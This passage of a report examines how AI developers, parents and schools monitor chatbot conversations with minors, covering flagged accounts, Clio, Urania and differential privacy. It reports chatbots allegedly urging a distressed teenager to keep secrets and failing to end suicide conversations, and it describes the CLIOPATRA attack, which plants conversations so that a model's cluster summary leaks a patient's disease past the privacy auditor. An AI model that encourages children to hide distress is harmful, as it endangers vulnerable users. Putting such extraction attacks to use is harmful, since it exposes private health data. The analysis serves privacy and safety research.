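The order created a huge store of conversations that users had tried to erase, which reduced their privacy without making them safer. OpenAI said that it kept the data apart and let only a small legal and security team open it, and only to meet legal obligations. That restriction was proper, but it also meant that a deleted chat in which the model had encouraged a child to hide her distress could sit in the archive for months without anyone looking for it.

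### Two disputes over flagged conversations

OpenAI's software reportedly flagged the accounts involved in both the Raine lawsuit and the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Raine family alleges that the company did nothing with the flags. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people at the company read the conversations and then decided not to call the police.

The *First Amended Complaint* that Edelson PC filed for the Raines alleges that flags on Adam's messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16, and by March he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day. The lawyers say OpenAI could have ended these conversations or sent them to reviewers, as it already blocked requests for copyrighted text, but chose not to do so for self-harm.

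They also allege that the last photograph Adam uploaded, a few hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm, although it showed what he was about to use. A person who had read the preceding weeks of messages would have understood the picture immediately. The rising weekly count was a better signal than the photograph's score. Anyone who argues that the flags should have triggered an automatic response has to account for this, because a system that waited for a high score on the final message would not have responded.

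In one of these allegations, the lawyers write that analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" warning signs such as isolation and planning. They are accusing OpenAI of failing to run an analysis it was capable of, not of seeing the results and ignoring them. The difference matters for judging how much the company knew, though perhaps not how much it should have done.

In its answer, OpenAI also says Adam told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law. That history is relevant to the cause of his death, but it does not explain what happened to the flags. Nor does the company's statement that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line without anyone at the company knowing about the user.

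Courts have not settled what a developer owes users in this position. A San Francisco judge is handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would make it subject to the stricter rules on defective products, or a service, as OpenAI maintains. The newest case concerns a 15-year-old boy who died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine. The boy's father alleges that when his son asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

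The other dispute began on 10 February 2026, when Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Canadian Press, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The case concerns misuse rather than misbehaviour by the model, but it is the best-documented example of what happens after an account is flagged.

OpenAI does not dispute the outline of events. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then examined it. They closed it for breaking the usage policy but did not tell the police, because they found no "credible and imminent planning". CP24 (2026) reported that the company confirmed staff had considered a referral. OpenAI contacted the police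 only after the attack, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

It is less certain how divided the staff were. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some wanted to alert the police, and that OpenAI's leaders decided against it. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* repeats that account but says OpenAI has only partly confirmed the reporting. The firm represents the Raines, so it has an interest in the story.

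After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and the system meant to catch returning users missed it. OpenAI found the account only after the police had published her name. If OpenAI had kept the first account open and monitored it, reviewers might have seen more, but the company would have continued to serve someone it considered dangerous.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, and a user no longer has to state a target, a method and a time before the company makes a referral. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account under the new protocol. The evidence is the same under either protocol, so the account went unreported because of the old threshold. Nobody outside the company knows how many similar accounts that summer belonged to people who never hurt anyone. The base rate matters for police referrals too, because a threshold low enough to catch one attacker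 may also send officers to the homes of many angry teenagers who were writing fiction.

A company that reads more of its users' chats also takes on more legal risk. OpenAI is asking a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is much easier to make if no employee has read the chats. But a company that reads less can still be sued over harm it failed to notice, and collecting more data also carries legal risk. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a proposed class action over the collection of children's data, filed a day before the eight states' suits in October.

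### Alerts to parents

Parental alerts involve someone who knows the child in oversight. Once a parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts, the parent may be told about a serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating, or an account closure over violence. Trained reviewers check the first two kinds of alert before they are sent. OpenAI is also introducing notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account over a threat of violence, and these may follow a different review process.

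The alert names the type of concern and suggests where to find support. It includes no part of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff will not supply a transcript. This at least keeps a girl's words from her parents if she has written about an abusive father or a pregnancy. But parents cannot tell whether the alert is a mistake or see how ChatGPT replied. Adam Raine's parents found the replies they complain of because they had his phone. Under the present system, they might have learned much sooner that he was in danger, but not how the chatbot was answering him.

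Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, the parent receives a notice but no further alerts. Like the proposed child flag, the scheme mainly reaches families already paying attention, and it also needs the child's agreement. It depends on ChatGPT's estimate of the user's age too, since alerts end when the system classifies an account holder as having turned 18.

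OpenAI accepts some false alarms and would rather send too many alerts than too few, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025). That may be a sensible preference for a worried parent, but an alert that prompts hostile parents to search their gay teenager's room may cause the crisis it was meant to prevent. OpenAI's help page gives no figures on how many alerts the company sends, how many prove right or what parents then do, so there is no way yet to judge whether the benefits outweigh such cases.

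Meta took a different approach in October 2025, when it announced that parents would be able to see the topics their teenagers discuss with its AI, but not the conversations themselves. Parents can receive topic summaries without an emergency, and no stranger has to judge a child's state of mind. The usefulness of the summaries depends on how specific the topics are. A broad label such as "health" gives a parent almost no information, but a narrower one such as "gender identity" may reveal something the teenager was not ready to share. The summaries also cover only what the child discussed, not how well the model behaved.

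### Monitoring software in schools

Many American schools do their own screening with software from companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly. The software scans what students write in school accounts or on school devices, sometimes including what they type into a chatbot. A classifier or word list flags passages, an employee checks them at some companies, and the school receives an alert with the text. The school therefore gets the full text, while the chatbot's developer may have only a label.

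In the autumn of 2025, Gaggle's software alerted a school in Deland, Florida, after a 13-year-old asked ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class. The boy said he was trolling a friend, and the police arrested him. The software worked as its makers intended. Its report was about the boy, and whether ChatGPT had answered him properly had little effect on what followed.

Evidence on the benefits is limited. For a 2023 study of software that monitors students for suicide risk, RAND, a research institute, interviewed school staff and others. The interviewees described alerts that identified students nobody at the school had known were struggling. Those accounts matter, since identifying one such student may justify a lot of wasted effort. But the researchers found little evidence on whether the software reduces suicides, and a school cannot easily know what would have happened without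 the alert.

The Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 came from homework. About a third of the alerts were therefore real, compared with 2% in the hypothetical service. A higher share is expected because Gaggle looks for distress and threats, which are much more common than one rare fault in a model, and because its staff discard many false alarms before the school sees them. The Lawrence figure doesn't include the material those staff read and dismissed.

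Even a correct alert can harm a student by revealing private information to school officials. The Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring, and the district accidentally released almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. The reporters found at least six students whom the alerts had potentially outed to school officials after the students wrote about being gay or transgender or about their gender identity. The software had detected distress and passed on the reason for it. The district's release then exposed the same passages again, as Bondu had exposed its transcripts.

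A 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, suggests that this is not rare. In the survey, 29% of LGBTQ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Many students can report the same incident, so the share whom the software has actually outed must be lower, perhaps much lower. The survey also found that 44% of teachers knew of a student whom the police had contacted because of monitoring.

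Schools could reduce these harms without giving up alerts. They could send the first notice to a counsellor, involve the police only if there is a specific threat, and tell the reviewer to describe the danger but omit what the student said about her sexuality. A student who knows about the software may also stop writing about her troubles on a school device and move to a private account, where neither the school nor its vendor will see them.

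The chatbot's developer benefits least from this screening. A school that receives an alert can see the model's reply only if the software captured both sides of the conversation, and it has no routine reason to forward the reply. It could remove anything that identifies the student, send the developer only the reply, and ask whether it broke the rules. That would take a few minutes for each real alert. A district like Lawrence, with around 400 real alerts in ten months, could manage this, and only some of those alerts would involve a chatbot.

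## Aggregate summaries written by a model

A developer can study conversations without employees reading them if a language model reads them and reports only what many have in common. Anthropic published the design of such a system, Clio, in December 2024 and now calls it Anthropic Insights. Unlike a classifier, which finds only what someone has defined beforehand, Clio sorts conversations into groups that are not defined in advance, so in principle it can reveal a failure that nobody thought to look for.

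Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) say they built Clio partly to protect privacy. They add that reading disturbing chats can harm reviewers, and that no human team could keep up with millions of messages a day. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

### From a conversation to a cluster

Suppose the developer of a maths tutor used a system like Clio, and one of the conversations was with the 12-year-old whom the tutor told to skip breakfast before a test and not to worry her mother.

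A small, cheap model first reads the whole conversation and answers an analyst's questions about it, which Anthropic calls facets. Ordinary software handles the simplest facets, such as the number of messages, and the model handles the rest, such as the language or the user's request. Its instructions limit it to two sentences and forbid names, places and other proper nouns. For this girl, it might write that the user asked for advice about feeling sick before school tests.

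An embedding model then turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means uses these lists to sort the answers into k clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The analyst chooses k, which can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the values of k it uses secret because they would help abusers work out how much coordinated activity is too little to form its own cluster.

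Next, a larger model reads a random sample of 50 answers from each cluster, along with 50 similar answers from outside it, and writes a name and a two-sentence description for the cluster. The girl's conversation might end up with 4,000 others under "Advise students on exam nerves". Finally, the system arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and open narrower ones.

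The tutor's bad advice was left out at the first step because the question was about the girl's request, not the reply. An analyst could instead ask whether the assistant discouraged the user from telling a parent something, but would have to suspect that failure already. A broader question, such as what was wrong with the reply, would be more likely to catch unexpected failures, but it has other problems.

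### The four privacy layers

The first layer is the instruction to leave private details out of each answer. The second discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Without the account minimum, one user with many conversations could fill a cluster alone. The third instructs the model to omit private details when it describes a cluster. In the fourth, a model checks the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

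Anthropic's definition of private information includes facts about small groups, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Anthropic's grading scale runs from 1, for text that identifies an individual, to 5, for text that identifies nobody. A grade of 3 is acceptable and means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that these layers give no mathematical guarantee, which is hard to provide for free text. They rely on one layer catching what another misses. The minimum size is a fixed rule, but the other three layers depend on a language model following instructions or judging correctly, so the same weakness could affect all three.

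The model still reads each conversation in full, so a developer that used this method on children's chats would need the same parental consent or legal basis as for any other analysis of those chats.

### The tests of 2024

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio grouped the conversations and matched its groups to the topics, placing 94% of the conversations correctly, against 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second artificial set about unethical or dangerous subjects, the ones that matter most to a safety team. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to overlapping topics and to the model's tendency to avoid engaging with such material.

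A model checked data from 5,000 real conversations for private information at three stages. It flagged about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the individual summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. The model had correctly judged 98% of a separate set of 1,237 test examples.

Current models would probably do better than the old ones used in these tests. The accuracy figures have a more lasting limitation because they only cover topics. In guidance for researchers, Anthropic warns against citing them for questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, which the 2024 paper did not validate. Finding misbehaviour always requires judging the model's behaviour, so the 94% figure is weak evidence that Clio can find misbehaviour.

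### A different tool for enforcement

Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the company uses "a different version of Clio" to improve its safety systems. Most of the privacy protections are different in that version.

| | Research version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | Yes | No |
| Automated audit of the descriptions | Yes | No |
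| Results traceable to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who may see the results | Analysts, and sometimes outside researchers or the public | A small number of authorised staff |

Anthropic has good reasons for this, since it cannot ban an account it cannot identify, and a group of abusers may be smaller than any sensible minimum. The safety version found a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Authorised staff reviewed the accounts before the company removed them, and the company does not punish users automatically based on a cluster.

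Clio also helped Anthropic find errors in its classifiers. A model scored how concerning each conversation in a sample was, and analysts looked for clusters where the scores and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They had also wrongly flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. This comparison gives a developer evidence about the cases its classifiers missed, which it cannot get by reviewing flagged conversations. But the comparison treats the model's score as correct, so it cannot reveal failures that both the model and the classifiers overlook.

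Clio's privacy tests concern its research version, so a school or parent who reads about them should not assume that they describe the version that searches for harmful conversations. Both versions may be justified, but a developer that wants to use both on children's conversations should explain them separately.

### How a minimum of 50 hides 20 cases

Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". Suppose the hypothetical service gives 20 harmful replies among minors' 1,000,000 monthly conversations, and its developer analyses every conversation with a minimum cluster size of 50. Even if the software puts all 20 cases in their own cluster, that cluster is too small to be shown to the analyst.

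More probably, the 20 cases would not form their own cluster. K-means assigns every conversation to some group, so they might all join the 4,000 conversations about exam nerves, where they would be 0.5% of the total. There is about a 78% chance that the 50 answers used to write the description would include none from these 20 cases. If one appears, it will probably make no difference, since the instructions call for a name that reflects most of the answers.

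The developer could pool cases from several months. At 20 cases a month, collecting 50 would take two and a half months on average, and longer if the rule also required 50 accounts and some users had more than one case. If the service deletes conversations after 30 days, it will almost certainly never hold 50 at once. It could keep the short summaries for longer, but they may also be personal data.

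Removing the minimum, as the safety version does, would let an analyst see a description of a cluster of 20 children's conversations, which could lead back to their accounts.

Developers can find rarer behaviour if they define it first. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. A small model discarded conversations with little relevance, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers used clustering only after this rating, to condense 7,200 moderate or severe cases into 132 descriptions.

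The failure in the hypothetical service is 38 times rarer than that. A sample of 1.5 million would contain about 30 cases, still fewer than 50. At such low rates, the rating model's false alarms could outnumber the real cases, as a classifier's could. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This suggests that large errors were rare, but it does not show how many of the severe cases were real.

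Privacy restrictions limited the study to single transcripts, so it could not have followed a user through months of separate chats like Adam Raine's. In separate data from users who had rated replies, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer trying to protect young users may therefore never notice such failures if it waits for poor ratings.

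### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of its usage data. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first time outsiders had run public independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

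The conversations came only from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic excluded Team and Enterprise customers and everyone who used Claude through another company's product. METR's sample, from the programming tool Claude Code, contained only users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The pilot offers almost no evidence about children, because Anthropic does not allow under-18s to use its own app and the pilot excluded any child using Claude through another company's product, such as a tutoring app.

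The researchers wrote the facets, tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models, and sent the final versions to Anthropic to run. They never saw the conversations Anthropic analyzed. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description and withheld some before giving the researchers the rest.

| Study | Product | Share of reviewed clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
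|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one facet that Anthropic removed entirely, because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions.

The two accounts of what Anthropic withheld from Stanford differ. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* that Anthropic removed conversations that did not comply with its usage policies. Anthropic says it shared most clusters about misuse and redacted only those that described how users had got around its safeguards. Under either account, the missing few per cent would particularly interest anyone studying how those safeguards fail.

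Anthropic's contracts limited its review to users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company, which gave them real independence in what they could conclude, but Anthropic ran the software and decided which results to release.

The method worked well for common behaviour. Shao and colleagues found friction, such as a misunderstanding or an error, in 49.7% of conversations. They traced 8.3% of those cases to the model making something up. That is about 4% of all conversations, roughly 2,000 times the rate of the harmful reply in the hypothetical service.

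### Errors that nobody can check

The pilot also showed that results are hard to validate when nobody may read the conversations. The Stanford team tested each facet on ten conversations from WildChat. The model's labels initially matched the researchers' 56% of the time, and the team rewrote the questions until the labels matched on all ten. This is a weak test because the team used the same conversations to improve the questions and to check them. Even ten correct answers on ten new conversations would be compatible with an error rate of about 26%.

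WildChat also contains more casual and creative chats than Claude's traffic. According to Anthropic, some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users. Anthropic's teams can spend weeks revising a question, but outside researchers could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

Some errors are predictable. If a facet is defined as what was wrong with each conversation, with no option for "nothing", the model will report a fault every time. The instructions for naming clusters also slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. As a result, the model can label ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence". This bias helps an analyst notice possible harms but exaggerates how frequent and serious they are.

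Cluster sizes are unreliable too. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring prevalence with fixed categories and using open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains. This makes the prevalence figures more reliable, but the developer must again decide in advance what to count.

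### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing the three sets of results, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users or otherwise break the company's privacy rules, which drew on the EU regulators' three tests for anonymity. It could not identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a violation, since the project had many unrelated users, but repeated phrases could in theory expose a private tool in the same way.

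Anthropic also accepts that readers can sometimes work out a number it has withheld. If a cluster of 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, the remaining conversation must have high frustration. The company treats this as a harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. A school would have reason to apply a stricter rule to counts of children's conversations about self-harm.

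The audit is good evidence that an outsider with only the published results would find it hard to identify anyone. It did not test an attacker who can also add conversations before the analysis begins.

### CLIOPATRA

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested that kind of attacker on a local copy of Clio rather than Anthropic's live system. The researchers mixed 1,000 chats from WildChat with an invented medical conversation. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the patient's disease. The attacker planted conversations designed to join the patient's cluster and make the model's description of it reveal the disease. The researchers repeated the test for 100 invented patients.

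The attack extracted the disease in up to 65% of cases when a copy of Clio ran on Qwen models, but the figure was 17% with Claude models. Nearly 100% of the diseases it named were correct. Success fell as the number of chats grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack worked on 26% of patients among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

The minimum cluster size offered little protection because the planted conversations counted towards it. A cluster of 50 could contain 49 planted conversations and one from a real patient. In a separate test, the automated auditor flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the best possible privacy grade. This weakens the 2024 finding that no cluster description contained private information, because that finding relied on a similar auditor.

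Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but so difficult that the effort is "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's sampling dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. A random sample from an enormous number of conversations would also have to include enough of the planted ones, and these would have to be similar enough to form a cluster above the minimum size and go unnoticed by both software and staff.

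Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot makes the attack more plausible, because an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, could learn the details of a study in advance. They also argue that malicious users already have very large numbers of conversations with Claude, and that a privacy audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than the most likely one. To get past human review, they built a version of the attack whose descriptions looked like harmless requests for help with a research paper. It still worked, though less often with most of the models.

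For Anthropic's own studies, the company probably has the better argument. If a study samples 1% of conversations, there is a 99% chance that a particular person's conversation is not in it, and planting more fakes does not change that. But the argument depends on size. A school district might analyse all of the few thousand conversations that its pupils had with a tutor last month. A classmate could know a girl's age, something about her worries and the hours when the class uses the tutor. Those conditions are much closer to the 1,000-chat experiment, so a method that is reasonably safe for a large general chatbot may be unsafe for a small service aimed at children. (Urania, a similar system that adds random noise to its results, resisted the attack better but produces less useful summaries.)

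### The price of a larger minimum

After the Imperial audit, Anthropic said it would raise its minimum cluster sizes "substantially" in future studies. Larger minimums should make it harder to recognise a little-used tool or a small group of people, but they also mean a behaviour must be more common before anyone can see it. The table assumes the software sorts every case perfectly, so real limits would be worse.

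| Minimum cluster size | Rarest behaviour visible, on average, in 250,000 conversations | Rarest visible in 1,000,000 | Months needed to collect enough cases at 20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 25 |

When OpenAI studied how people use ChatGPT, it published only results that covered at least 100 users, according to Annamalai and colleagues, so a minimum of 100 is not extreme. With a minimum of 500, the hypothetical developer would have to wait more than two years, and it would probably replace the model several times in that period.

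A small experiment suggests how much such a rule removes. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 artificial conversations and published a summary of each cluster. The summaries quoted users' text, which Clio avoids, and 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings leaked at least one. A minimum cluster size of 25, combined with software that deletes such strings, stopped every leak the test could detect. The combination also reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, a loss of 41%.

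The hidden clusters were small and together held only about 7% of the conversations, judging by how many planted strings they contained. An analyst would still see nearly all of the traffic but would miss two-fifths of the subjects, including the most unusual ones. Anthropic avoids some of this loss by merging clusters that are too small, which keeps their conversations in the results but under a description that may cover several unrelated activities.

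Larger minimums also limit comparisons between groups, because the minimum applies to each combination of categories as well as to each cluster. Suppose a developer has found 200 harmful replies to teenagers, spread evenly across the ages from 13 to 17. With a minimum of 50, it could report the total, but each age would have only 40 cases, so the rule would hide the figures for all five ages.

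## Differential privacy and sealed processing

A developer can use differential privacy, which adds random noise to every count before publication, instead of withholding small counts. If each teenager contributed at most one conversation, the developer could report the 40 harmful replies at each of the five ages, usually with an error of no more than three. But the developer still holds the logs behind those counts, and its staff can open them, which sealed processing is meant to prevent.

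### The guarantee

Suppose the hypothetical service publishes how many harmful replies minors received in a month. A classmate who somehow knew about every other case could subtract them and learn whether one particular girl received such a reply. Differential privacy limits what he can learn by making any published result nearly as likely without her data as with it. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition:

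Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the procedure that produces the result, and S is any set of possible results. D and D′ are datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. The inequality must hold for every such pair, in either order. The privacy budget, ε, limits how far apart the two probabilities may be, and δ is a small allowance for results that break that limit. Simple counts can use a δ of zero.

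If ε is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the girl's record as without it. A classmate who initially saw a 50% chance that she was in the count could become at most 73% sure. With an ε of 0.1 the maximum is 52.5%, and with an ε of 5 it is 99.3%, which barely limits what the classmate could learn.

The guarantee holds however much the classmate already knows. Planting fake conversations defeated Clio's minimum cluster size in the CLIOPATRA attack, but it does not help him here because the fakes are in both datasets. The noise could also easily account for small differences between tables, such as the gap between 47 and 46 flagged pupils in the earlier school-district example.

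### The price of a count

The amount of noise a count needs depends on its sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change it. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, and its standard deviation is about 1.4 times the scale. Suppose the true count is 20 with the girl and 19 without her. With a scale of 1, a published figure of 21 is e (about 2.7) times as likely with her as without her, which is the largest ratio an ε of 1 allows.

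The table applies this to the service's 20 harmful replies, with ε at 1 throughout.

| What one user can affect | Sensitivity | Standard deviation of the noise | Range of the published figure, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, in one count | 1 | 1.4 | 17 to 23 |
| Up to ten conversations, in one count | 10 | 14 | −10 to 50 |
| One conversation, in any or all of 100 counts that share the budget | 100 | 141 | −280 to 320 |

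In the first row, the noise is smaller than the ordinary variation from month to month, so the developer loses very little by adding it. In the second row, the noise is nearly as large as the count. The developer also has to discard any conversations beyond the limit of ten, and so loses part of the record of its heaviest users. It can avoid most of the noise by counting the children who received a harmful reply rather than the replies, because each child then changes the count by at most one. But a child who received forty harmful replies is then counted the same as a child who received one.

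The third row shows the cost of a wide search. The problem is not the number of categories as such. If each conversation could have only one label, a hundred categories would need no more noise than one. But a conversation in which a tutor tells a nervous girl to skip breakfast and not to worry her mother is about exams, food and secrecy. A developer that allows only one label may well file it under exams. (Noise from a bell-shaped distribution, which uses δ, would reduce the 141 to around 50, still more than twice the count.)

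Categories that nobody defined beforehand are harder still to report privately, because a category's name can identify someone. If a model invents a label for one girl's unusual problem, publishing the label reveals that she used the service, whatever count is published with it. A standard remedy is to publish an invented label only if its noisy count passes a threshold. With ε at 1, δ at one in a million and one label per conversation, the threshold is about 14, so the 20 harmful replies would pass if the model gave them all the same label. With five labels per conversation, the threshold rises to about 75, and that label would almost certainly go unpublished.

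Privacy budgets also add up over time. A girl who uses the tutor every month and appears in twelve monthly reports, each with an ε of 1, has a weaker guarantee for the year, with a total ε of 12. To hold the yearly total to 1, the developer would have to set each month's ε to 1/12, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 to 17.

A large service can therefore publish a few well-chosen counts with little loss of accuracy. This is harder for a single school because the noise is just as large when there are few pupils, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 makes a count of two nearly useless.

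### Urania

Google researchers built Urania to find unforeseen topics, as Clio does, but with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* points out that Clio's privacy protection may not hold up as models change.

Like Clio, Urania first summarises each conversation and turns the summary into a list of numbers. It then groups the conversations with a noisy version of k-means that outputs only the cluster centres. Urania assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.

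Next, it adds noise to each cluster's size and skips any cluster whose noisy size falls below a threshold. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. Another model then writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone. Since the keywords are already differentially private, nothing the model does with them can weaken the privacy guarantee.

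The girl's conversation might contribute "exam", "anxiety" and "breakfast". Unless the keyword list includes a word for secrecy, the description cannot include the tutor's advice to hide the problem. Developers can build the list from public chats, or from the private ones by using more of the privacy budget. Noise can also push an empty cluster's count over the threshold. Urania then picks keywords at random and describes a group of conversations that does not exist.

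Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their own simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chats. They measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's descriptions.

| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Overlap in topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 0.461 |
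| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the private clustering, which puts many centres where there are few conversations. Between the first two private settings, the number of summaries fell by only 11%, but the overlap in topics fell by 36%. They suspect that the method systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which, and that uncertainty is worrying for a safety team.

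Language models acting as judges nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because a few common keywords produce a tidy description. The judges looked at randomly chosen conversations, most of which would be about common subjects, so their preference is weak evidence about rare failures. When the judges scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

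The name "high privacy" also overstates the protection. The setting uses a privacy budget of 2 for clustering and 1 each for keywords, cluster sizes and the keyword list, for a total of 5. At that budget, the classmate could in theory become 99.3% sure, although a real attacker would probably be much less certain. The guarantee also protects one conversation rather than one user. For a girl with forty conversations, the budget rises to 200, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

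### Private semantic plans

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) gives up open-ended discovery to improve measurement. Urania forms new clusters on every run, so a developer cannot compare March's clusters with April's. Conversations about secrecy may also be scattered across dozens of clusters, so a developer cannot count them by adding up cluster sizes.

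Razeghi's system, DP-SPIN, starts from a list of concepts fixed without looking at the protected conversations. Each conversation divides a total weight of at most 1 among a few of these concepts. The system adds up each user's weights and scales them down if they exceed a set limit, so that the privacy guarantee covers everything the user wrote. It then adds the weights across all users, adds noise, and releases the leading concepts with their noisy totals. Razeghi calls this release a semantic plan, and the language model writes the report from it alone.

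Dividing the weight keeps the sensitivity low but makes the totals harder to interpret. If each of the 20 harmful replies splits its weight equally among exams, food and secrecy, secrecy receives a total of about 6.7, which the developer could mistake for seven conversations even though secrecy appears in all 20 replies. A rare concept may also be missing from the list of leading concepts. The developer could fix that by using a short list of only the failures it cares about, but this would be close to publishing a few predefined counts.

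Razeghi also points out that a private release does not make a model's claims about it true. This applies to every system in which a model writes the final prose. A model could write that secrecy was the tutor's most common fault when secrecy ranks fourth in a private table, and the error would violate nobody's privacy. DP-SPIN therefore has a verifier that rejects reports that mention concepts missing from the plan, misstate a value, reverse a comparison or claim an unsupported rank.

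The verifier can only check the report against the plan. If the software that assigned the weights classified jokes as cries for help, the plan is wrong, and so is any report that matches it. Razeghi tested the system on consumer complaints and on reviews of beauty products and restaurants. Children's conversations with a chatbot are probably harder to sort into fixed concepts.

### Sealed hardware

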